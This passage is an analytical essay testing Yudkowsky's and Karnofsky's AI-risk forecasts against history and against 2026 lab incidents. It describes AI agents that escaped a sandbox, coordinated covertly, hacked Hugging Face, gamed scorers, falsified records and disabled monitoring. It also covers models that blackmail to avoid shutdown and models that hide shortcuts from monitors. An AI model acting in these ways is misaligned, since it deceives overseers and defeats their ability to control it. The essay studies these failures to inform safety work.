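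A misaligned AI could be an especially bad common cause of failure, because it can look for barriers to disable. Suppose a lab uses one model to monitor other systems, review code and maintain the security software. If this model has a 60% chance of being trustworthy, and all five barriers fail when it isn't, the chance of survival falls from 97% to 58%. A sixth barrier that depends on the same model would raise that chance only to 59%.

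The barriers may also need managers who act on alarms and an uncompromised network. If each of these conditions also has a 60% chance of holding, the chance of survival falls to 21%. With six such conditions at 50% each, it falls to 1.5%, almost exactly where the chain started. Anyone assessing a lab's safeguards should therefore ask what they all depend on before counting them.

### The first critical try

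Engineers usually strengthen barriers by studying the failures that got through. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that this method stops working on the first critical try, when a system becomes able to take over. Developers can find out why a weaker system misbehaved and train a better one, but nobody would survive a fatal failure to learn from it, so developers can only study failures that happened under safer conditions.

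He thought that with unlimited retries people would find working methods within a hundred years. But he expected five other actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, so waiting wouldn't be safe either.

Yudkowsky returned to the argument with examples from engineering and war in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). In November 1982, after the Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so it could never receive a correction. A misaligned AI that tampered with its own monitoring would likewise disable the means of fixing its errors.

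NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer probe in 1992 and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer had leaked during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but they had never flown this probe through these conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their book that AI developers have no comparable theory of the systems they build.

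Yudkowsky's examples show that having only one chance is dangerous, but they don't show how likely failure is. Viking 1 was also the first American attempt to land on Mars, and it succeeded. A commenter on the post pointed out that both sides in a war may have only one chance, and one of them often wins. An AI that attempts a takeover may also have only one chance, although a failed attempt might not prevent the next one.

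Passing the first critical try may not end the danger either, because the barriers have to hold on every later try too. Five barriers that together let through 3.1% of attempts have a 53% chance of stopping 20 independent attempts in a row, but only a 4% chance of stopping 100. Another commenter noted that the risk on each try has to shrink quickly for humanity to survive indefinitely. If the chance of failure on the nth try falls only in proportion to 1/n, a failure eventually becomes certain. If it starts at 3.1% and halves each time, the total risk stays below 6.3%.

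### Does practice carry over?

The main reply, from Christiano, is that researchers can learn from smaller failures. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, agrees in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). He adds that people sometimes get complicated things, such as the moon landing, right the first time by practicing in similar situations with lower stakes. Two months before Apollo 11, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometers of the moon's surface and came back.

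Christiano also argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that developers can keep training their systems for good behavior as capability gradually rises, rather than having to jump from weak systems to strong ones all at once. He thinks Yudkowsky assumes without good reason that the nature of AI will change sharply along the way.

Yudkowsky answers that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because the borrower knows the difference and may wait for the larger sum before cheating. An AI might similarly behave better in a rehearsal than when the stakes are real. Apollo 10 didn't have this problem, because conditions on the moon were the same for a rehearsal as for a landing.

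*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* goes further and treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. When the capacity first appears, it may control very little of what the system does. Experiments would then mostly teach researchers about the system's older, specialized habits, and methods that worked on those habits would fail once the new capacity took over. The essay concedes that researchers could learn from a weak AGI with tools good enough to find the right part of it. Its pessimistic conclusion depends on this sharp division, which it supports mainly with analogies from mathematics.

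A nuclear test shows that experience can mislead even people who understand the basic science. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which American designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. They had expected one form of lithium in the fuel to contribute almost nothing, but it contributed a great deal. An earlier hydrogen bomb had used a different fuel, so testing it hadn't revealed the mistake. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation, but physicists survived and corrected their calculations.

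Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much researchers need to learn from practice. Neither claims that practice teaches nothing or that it teaches everything. Suppose there are 20 separate alignment problems, and each one left unsolved has an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If practice lets researchers solve ten of them, the chance of survival is 0.1%. If they solve 18, it is 25%, and if they solve 19, it is 50%. A lab could truthfully report that it had solved most of the problems and still be very unsafe. But if researchers learn a general method that solves the hidden problems along with the visible ones, the chance of survival could be much higher than 50%.

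### Smallpox

Karnofsky cites smallpox as a global threat that people defeated through a messy effort. When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, the disease was infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about two million. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

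Much of the work was messy. Many early vaccine batches were too weak, some officials hid outbreaks, and vaccinators had to work through wars. In 1972, doctors in Yugoslavia failed to recognize smallpox for weeks after a pilgrim brought it home from Iraq. It infected 175 people and killed 35 before the government contained it and vaccinated about 18 million people.

The campaign could recover from such mistakes because it didn't have to stop every infection. If each patient would otherwise infect about five others, preventing 85% of those infections leaves an average of 0.75 new cases per patient. A hundred cases then lead to 75, then 56, and the outbreak dies out. The virus also couldn't plan how to evade the vaccinators.

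Other parts of the work met a high standard. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested vaccine from around the world, and health workers searched from house to house for cases. The WHO required at least two years of searching without a new case before it certified a country free of the disease. Eradication required finding every chain of infection, so the campaign became less tolerant of gaps as it neared its goal.

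In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer named Janet Parker caught the disease at the University of Birmingham in England, where she worked above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died on 11 September. Her mother also caught it but survived, and health officials quarantined several hundred people. The head of the laboratory, Henry Bedson, killed himself.

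The official inquiry blamed a leak from the laboratory, though experts still dispute how the virus reached her. WHO inspectors had already told Bedson that his facilities fell short of their standards. He had told them the laboratory's work was declining, when he was actually increasing it to finish before the laboratory closed. A lab rushing to finish dangerous work can defeat a sound rule in the same way.

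Officials contained the outbreak because people still had vaccine and knew how to use it. But once the disease was gone from nature, any laboratory that kept the virus could bring it back, so governments consolidated the known stocks in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Even so, in 2014 American government scientists found six forgotten vials in a storage room in Maryland, and two contained live virus. The messy campaign removed nearly all the danger, but managing what remains requires the kind of care that Yudkowsky demands from AI labs.

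### Nuclear weapons

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite some alarming mistakes. In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Patricia Lewis and colleagues at the think tank Chatham House counted 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when nuclear weapons were nearly used.

On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. In both cases, the people in charge had information that didn't come from the faulty part.

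An accident in January 1961 shows how one cause can defeat several barriers. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The breakup set off much of the arming sequence in one of them, as if the crew had released it on purpose. A weapons safety expert later concluded that three of that bomb's four safety devices had failed to stop the sequence, and that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

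From 1968, American weapons designers aimed for a much stricter standard, less than a one in a million chance that a weapon would detonate in an accident. When bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear blast. The designers had done part of the job very well, even though crews were flying armed bombers in a way that made crashes likely.

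Leaders could recover from a false alarm until somebody launched a missile, which they couldn't call back. A nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors, so it isn't quite the kind of failure that Yudkowsky has in mind, but it is close enough to show how far barriers can be trusted. If each of the 13 cases had carried a 50% chance of nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it every time would have been 1 in 8,192. The barriers were probably better than that. But with a 5% risk in each case, the chance of avoiding it 13 times is 51%, so the record is compatible with a serious danger. At that risk, another 26 cases, or about 80 years' worth at the same rate, would bring a 74% chance of nuclear use.

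### Covid-19

Soares and Christiano both count the response to Covid-19 as evidence against humanity's competence. Soares writes that the US government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use it. He picks out the worst moments from several months of policy, but the failure on testing was real. Faulty test kits from the federal disease agency delayed testing in February 2020, and regulators didn't make it easier for other laboratories to use their own tests until the end of that month.

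Governments around the world handled the Covid pandemic badly, though some did far better than others. The WHO estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. New Zealand, which closed its borders and eliminated early outbreaks, recorded about 25 Covid deaths in 2020, while the United States recorded about 350,000, roughly 200 times as many per person. Yet the Global Health Security Index had ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness in 2019. That ranking is a reason for caution about giving AI labs high marks for their written safety plans.

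With the Covid vaccines, by contrast, practice on an earlier threat carried over almost perfectly. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. Researchers could work so quickly partly because they had already learned, while studying the related disease MERS, how to stabilize the protein that the vaccine teaches the body to recognize. In a trial with about 43,000 participants, the vaccine prevented 95% of symptomatic cases. A team at Imperial College London later estimated, based on officially reported Covid deaths, that Covid vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use.

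The Covid vaccine fits the picture of safety measures as barriers, since one excellent measure saved millions of people after the early ones had failed. But the vaccine took 11 months, and people had that time only because Covid killed a small share of those it infected. An AI that could take control within weeks would leave no time to develop a late remedy. Soares also considers the pandemic a warning that governments wasted, and he expects them to waste a warning about AI. WHO members did adopt a pandemic agreement, but not until May 2025.

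### What survivors can infer

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record is misleading about extinction risks. A species can't find in its own past an event that wiped it out, so it will tend to underestimate how likely such events are. The paper is mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but people make the same argument about the Cold War.

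Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among the worlds that still contain people, the share that had the catastrophe is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is about 9%, so the real chance of the catastrophe is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their history. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and the paper concludes that we can't reliably use history to estimate the chance of events that would certainly kill everyone.

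The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence from survival, since a long survival suggests that the rate of disasters is low. He shows that this cancels out the other effect, which is that survivors should expect to find fewer disasters in their past than the real rate would produce. For instance, once people know how many eruptions there were, the chance that none was fatal depends on how deadly eruptions are, not on how often they occur. The lack of a fatal eruption therefore gives them no reason to raise their estimate of the rate.

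Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. She has the same relevant evidence as a person on Earth, so she should reach the same conclusion. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* also criticizes the argument, using a rival theory of how to reason from one's own existence. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* defends the opposite view of the Cold War, arguing that if there are many versions of Earth, a significant share of them have suffered a nuclear catastrophe, so our luck is weak evidence of stability.

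Thomas has the stronger argument. Suppose the yearly risk of a war that kills everyone is either 0.5% or 3%, and both seem equally likely at first. The chance of surviving 80 years is 67% at the lower risk and 9% at the higher one. Survival is therefore good evidence for the lower risk, and after 80 years survivors should reduce their probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 12%.

For nuclear war, the choice between the two views matters less than it seems. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving such a war, the formula in *Anthropic Shadow* would give a correction of only 1.06 instead of 5.5. The choice matters more for AI takeover, but there the record is of little use anyway, because decades of survival without AI systems capable of taking over are almost no evidence of how humanity will fare once they exist.

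A more ordinary kind of survivorship bias does affect the historical cases. Thomas describes a man who seeks out people who lived to 100 on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned nothing about the diet, because he looked only at survivors. Anyone who picks smallpox to show that messy campaigns succeed makes much the same mistake, since it is the only human disease ever eradicated. The WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up on that goal in 1969. Its campaign to eradicate polio began in 1988 and missed its 2000 target by decades.

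## Which view better predicted events at AI labs

Events at the labs test the two views more directly than smallpox or the Cold War can. But Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both made predictions about how labs behave, such as whether they notice warnings and act on them, as well as about whether an AI takeover happens. A lab can be reckless for years without causing a catastrophe, or might cause one despite being careful, so lab conduct alone doesn't show who was right about takeover.

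So far we can test only the predictions about conduct. Neither man expected a takeover by systems too weak to carry one out, so the absence of a takeover by December 2026 is weak evidence for either view. Even if a pessimist had given a 5% chance of takeover by now and an optimist 1%, its absence would multiply the odds in favor of the pessimist's view by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

### Why one mishap settles so little

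In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It intended the agents to work alone, without internet access. They found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

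Karnofsky also expected fallible alignment, imperfect security and reckless people, even at the best labs, so this doesn't clearly favor Yudkowsky's view.

Bayes' rule determines how much such an event should change someone's mind. The new odds between two views are the old odds times the ratio of the event's probabilities under each view. Suppose a serious incident by the end of 2026 had a 90% chance under Yudkowsky's view and an 80% chance under Karnofsky's. The ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so someone who began with even odds should now put 53% on Yudkowsky's view.

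Six independent incidents with the same figures would double the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's view. Incidents at a few similar labs with similar models aren't independent, so six of them would shift the odds by less. A quiet period would have been stronger evidence. Yudkowsky's view gave it a 10% chance and the other view gave it 20%, so it would have halved the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's view.

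To tell which view predicted better, we need events to which Karnofsky and Yudkowsky would have given clearly different probabilities. Neither put numbers on the events below, so we have to infer what each would have said beforehand, and hindsight makes that easy to get wrong. Still, several of Karnofsky's hopes depended on technical premises that can now be tested, and Yudkowsky described in some detail how managers would respond to a warning.

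### More reinforcement learning than Karnofsky hoped for

In 2023 Karnofsky described the training of the most capable models as "lots of generative pretraining, tiny amounts of reinforcement learning." He found this encouraging because brief reinforcement learning gives a model few chances to earn better ratings by deceiving people. He also listed additions that might make such a model powerful enough to transform the world, including a longer memory and the ability to delegate tasks to copies of itself. He thought these additions would bring serious risks but would not clearly make the outlook unfavorable.

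Labs have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack partly to that training. During one run that contributed to the model most responsible for the attack, agents searched more and more often for hidden files and grading code, and probed the limits of their tools. Researchers call such behavior reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. The training reinforced it, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to do similar things in its hacking tests.

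Unauthorized communication also became more common during a training run. OpenAI believes the habit began in training where agents were allowed to delegate work to each other, and that they carried it into tasks they were supposed to do alone. Delegation was on Karnofsky's list of additions, but he had imagined that a model could delegate without further training.

The tests also gave agents a strong reason to cheat. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and METR found that some of the tasks were impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now wants its graders to reward a model for stopping safely or reporting a broken task, and to judge how a model did the work as well as whether it finished. Karnofsky had recommended something similar when he distinguished supervising each step from rating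 only the result.

Karnofsky had guessed that training would move in this direction, so his forecast didn't fail, but he lost one of his reasons for hope. Suppose someone had given each of the three main objections to his view a 40% chance of being right, and now gives 60% to the one about ambitious, misaligned aims. If the objections are independent, the chance that all three are wrong falls from 22% to 14%. That is still above the 10% he claimed for avoiding takeover, but to reach 10%, the rest of his story now has to work in about 70% of the cases where all three objections are wrong.

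The attack is less clear evidence about whether capable systems become ambitious. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords that might help the group. This looks like the pursuit of power that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from systems with almost any goal. But METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer, and activity fell as OpenAI's test runs ended. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to defeat a check they wrongly thought OpenAI's scorer performed.

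### How far good behavior carries over

Karnofsky thought a modest amount of training might be enough to make a model behave as its supervisors hoped, even in new situations. Yudkowsky expected training to produce the appearance of good behavior, which would not last once a system's abilities took it far beyond its training.

Anthropic has tested models with fictional dilemmas in which they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of cases, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score.

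A developer could get that score by training a model on cases that closely resemble the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this on older Claude models and found that it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better. The model's own misbehavior on the test fell to about zero, although it had not practiced resisting temptation itself.

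Explanations also seemed to help. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, reports that training on good responses reduced blackmail from 22% to 15% in one comparison, and that adding the ethical reasoning behind the responses reduced it to 3%. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test. Karnofsky had hoped for this kind of improvement, which takes little effort. The result is only slight evidence against Yudkowsky's view, since he expected the worst failures in far more capable systems, and these models all came before the first critical try.

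Other research is less encouraging. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested three versions of character training on a small open model. None produced egregious misalignment on a standard test, but the share of answers with subtle signs of misalignment rose from 1% in the original model to 15% after training on assigned rules, 40.5% on rules grounded in values, and 32.5% on bare rules. Some of these answers were merely politically sensitive, so the figures may exaggerate the problem. Still, the rules grounded in values had the highest rate, which counts against the view that giving a model reasons is enough. In a test with confidential documents,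 two of the trained models forwarded the documents to an outside address, which the original model declined to do.

After the July attack, OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test more than a hundredfold. On Karnofsky's view, this shows that an ordinary safeguard can help a great deal. But a system that behaves well only with the right instructions gives no protection when somebody leaves them out, as OpenAI did in July.

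Some agents refused to join the attack, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Karnofsky hopes that well-behaved AI systems will greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and in a sense they did here. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so 700 would be a few percent at most. The large majority didn't prevent the attack, because most of them had never found the message board and nobody had assigned them to watch the others. Greater numbers help only if the well-behaved systems can see what the others are doing and have some way to stop them.

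### AI systems as alignment researchers

Karnofsky and Christiano expected AI systems to do useful alignment research before they became too dangerous to use. Soares doubted that developers could train a system to do original alignment research without also giving it dangerous habits. This is the clearest technical disagreement between the two sides, and there is now some evidence on it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents tried to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

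That result would have been surprising if AI systems could do such work only after becoming ambitious and uncontrollable. But the agents worked on problems that people had already defined and could measure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that such tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how labs now train their strongest models. The company calls the results "early positive signals."

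Progress on measurable faults wouldn't much reassure Soares. He argues that a lab has to tell real solutions from fake ones, and the hardest problems may be ones that nobody knows how to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this ability by having models choose the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third scored below it.

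With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually produce a score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model may have had little or no skill. For the same reason, one score below chance isn't evidence that newer models are getting worse. There is no sign so far that models are becoming good at this kind of judgment as they improve at research.

A lab can't use a large volume of research if it can't tell which parts are good. Suppose AI systems produce 100 proposals, of which ten would work, and a judge assesses each one correctly 60% of the time. The judge will approve six of the good proposals and 36 of the bad ones, so only one in seven approved proposals will work. If the judge were right 77% of the time, just over one in four would work. If a reliable test exists, as it did for the ten faults, the lab can try everything and keep what passes. Karnofsky's hope is therefore best supported for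 problems that people already know how to test, and Soares's doubts are about problems they don't know how to test.

Karnofsky thought Soares should change his mind if AI systems became the main contributors to serious alignment papers. One impressive project on small models falls short of that result, but it comes closer than Soares's theory would suggest.

### Is oversight getting easier?

Modern models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and labs use other AI systems to check that reasoning for signs of trouble. Karnofsky hoped such checks would make it hard enough for models to deceive people, at least until people had safe systems of roughly human ability to help them. He conceded that oversight would probably become harder after that, since more advanced systems might, for instance, notice when they were being tested or learn to disguise their internal states.

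Some of those difficulties have arrived early. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. In one of its tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A perfect score on a blackmail test is less reassuring if the model suspects it is being tested.

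*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) gives a more direct example. It describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted, since the penalty partly taught the model to look better. Karnofsky had identified the same danger in training on a model's internal states, but hoped that a system of roughly human ability would find it too hard to disguise them. His hope might still hold for internal states, since they are harder to change than written reasoning. Google found the problem, explained it publicly, and cited it as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning. Christiano had expected this sort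 of learning from small failures.

Oversight can still work when a lab uses it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made that estimate after studying the attack, so the system might do worse against a new kind of attack. The problem in July was that OpenAI had chosen to monitor many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the hacking tests.

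Labs may not be able to rely on such monitoring for long. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, the company published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The current state of monitoring supports Karnofsky's view to the extent that fairly simple measures would have helped in July, but Yudkowsky's view better fits the trend toward models that are harder to supervise.

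### A warning that reached too few people

In Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, managers carry on after an uncertain warning because rivals are close behind and nobody knows what else to do. The warning sign soon vanishes. Events at OpenAI between May and July resembled this scenario but differed from it in several ways.

In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. By then the agents had overloaded a shared software service and caused an outage. The security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had created another message board. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the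 alarm on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first observations and a week after the height of the attack.

OpenAI had an early warning and carried on, and the sign of trouble disappeared for a few days. But the information never reached the right people, so OpenAI's leaders don't seem to have weighed a clear warning and rejected it. They also had remedies that the managers in Yudkowsky's story lacked. They could have turned on the monitors, isolated the tests better, or paused the tests until they understood what the team had seen in May.

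This account of who knew what comes from OpenAI itself. METR's investigation focused on the week of the attack and didn't cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's response. If the lawsuit discussed below produces evidence that senior managers understood the warning in May, the case will fit Yudkowsky's forecast much better. On the current evidence, he was right that the lab would carry on but partly wrong about the reason.

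Better reporting could help a lot if warnings aren't reaching managers, but it won't change much if managers ignore them because they feel they must win a race. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a run.

### What OpenAI did next

Yudkowsky also wrote that people don't suddenly make far more careful decisions once they are frightened. After the attack, OpenAI restricted its own work more than that would suggest. It isolated the model most responsible and stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet tools, until it had reviewed each kind of work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold.

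OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

The attack wasn't the only reason for these changes. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. A threshold OpenAI had set in advance therefore helped slow the company down, which is evidence that imperfect rules can work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached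 such thresholds. If the new version is weaker, it may not slow the company down again.

Other facts make the response look less impressive. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* notes that the company had in July dissolved the team responsible for the framework. In September, after the new measures began, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and had resumed by 24 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

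The second escape shows that the first round of repairs was incomplete. But OpenAI stopped again, over a less serious incident, so the first pause wasn't a one-time gesture for the public. Two weeks is much shorter than the three to six months Christiano had predicted, though the hold on the largest run lasted longer than two weeks. OpenAI's behavior is also hard to treat as typical of the industry, because Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause.

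California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also responded to the incident, suing OpenAI on 16 November for misleading and endangering the public. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, though it had made only 27 of them public. This allegation bears on how far outsiders can trust the public record.

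No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state had singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had made a thorough and open effort to understand what happened. Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests, which supports OpenAI's point about other labs but doesn't explain the gap between 80 and 27. If the figures are right and count the same kind of event, anyone who judged the company by its public disclosures would have seen about a third of the incidents.

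California is suing OpenAI under state consumer protection and nuisance laws. It wants court orders that would force the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. This is much less than the strict system of standards and monitoring that governments set up in one of Karnofsky's hopeful scenarios, in response to convincing evidence of danger. But California sued within four months of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents were responsible, which doesn't fit well with Soares's expectation that governments would waste a warning about AI.

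Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had underestimated how many agents took part, how much they communicated, and how willing they were to sacrifice their own scores to help the group. She also hadn't expected them to try to falsify records of their actions. Compared with the known cases of reward hacking from six months earlier, she thought the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to AI takeover, and she worries that the next warning may be less visible.

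She argues that these agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Agents that did try to hide might leave no clear evidence. She expects that within about six months, frontier agents will be capable of secretly keeping copies of themselves running inside an AI company. She isn't predicting a takeover in that time, since several more things would have to go wrong first. Her forecast can be checked around the end of February 2027, and it is awkward for Karnofsky because people can learn only from failures they notice.

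### Luck and skill

Some people would reject this exercise because results are poor evidence of skill where luck dominates. In poker, their example, a strong professional's edge over a competent player is about 5% of the money wagered, and luck matters more than this difference in skill over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands. Powerful AI will arrive only once, and political events are even less predictable than cards. On this argument, researchers should distrust signs that things are going well or badly, and the field should support many approaches, including some that look unpromising.

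The argument is right about the final outcome. Suppose good conduct by labs gives a 55% chance of survival and mediocre conduct gives 50%. If humanity survives, the odds that the labs behaved well rise by a factor of only 1.1, the same as in the example of a single mishap. Telling the two kinds of conduct apart by the usual statistical standards would take about 780 independent trials. Survival would therefore not vindicate the labs, nor would a catastrophe prove that they were unusually careless.

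But we can often judge a decision by what was known when it was made, without waiting for the result. OpenAI knew that it had reduced the safeguards on its models, and one of its teams had already seen agents reach the internet. It also had monitors that it was using elsewhere. Running the hacking tests without those monitors was a mistake, and would have been one even if the agents had stayed contained. A lab that ran similar tests without monitoring and had no incident deserves the same criticism.

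Luck also matters less when the same kind of event happens many times. Labs run huge numbers of agents, so researchers can measure a model's rate of hidden shortcuts much more reliably than whether humanity is on course to survive. A lab may then work to improve the numbers it can measure and mistake this for progress on what it can't measure. Google avoided that mistake when it examined more than the 61% fall in openly discussed shortcuts.

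The table lists the main predictions and the premises behind Karnofsky's hopes. The verdicts in the last column are judgments about how much more likely the evidence was under one view than under the other.

| Prediction or premise | What happened by December 2026 | Which view it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Both: even leading labs will have serious mishaps | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Neither, to any useful degree |
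| Karnofsky: powerful models might need little reinforcement learning, though he guessed they would get more | Labs used much more of it, and misbehavior grew during some of OpenAI's training | Yudkowsky |
| Karnofsky: modest training might carry over to new situations | Training in ethical advice carried over to a test of blackmail, but other research found narrow or uneven effects | Karnofsky, slightly |
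| Karnofsky and Christiano: AI systems will do useful alignment research before they become too dangerous | AI agents beat ideas from 28 researchers on ten measurable faults | Karnofsky |
| Soares: telling real alignment solutions from fake ones will be hard | Models judged research proposals at or near chance | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Yudkowsky: training may produce only the appearance of good behavior | Google's model hid a larger share of its shortcuts after accidental training on its reasoning | Yudkowsky |
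| Karnofsky: basic checks might catch misbehavior in systems of roughly human ability | OpenAI's later monitors would have caught the July attack, but models are becoming harder to oversee | Karnofsky for now, with the trend against him |
| Yudkowsky: a lab will receive an uncertain warning and carry on | OpenAI resumed its tests after one team had seen warning signs, which its leaders hadn't understood | Yudkowsky, mostly |
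| Yudkowsky: fear won't make people much more careful | OpenAI paused training twice and paid for much more monitoring | Karnofsky |
| Soares: governments will waste a warning about AI | California sued OpenAI within four months of its disclosure, but the suit is far from a system of safety standards | Karnofsky, slightly |
| Yudkowsky: AI takeover is nearly certain. Karnofsky: the chance of avoiding it is above 10% | No AI system has yet been able to take over | Untested |

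## Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

OpenAI slowed down in 2026 after its agents had attacked another company, whereas Anthropic had promised to slow down before anything went wrong. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a plan for managing catastrophic risk as its models become more capable. It promised to stop if it couldn't make them safe enough, but withdrew that promise in February 2026. The two standards judge the withdrawal differently because they depend on different facts.

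### The promise of 2023

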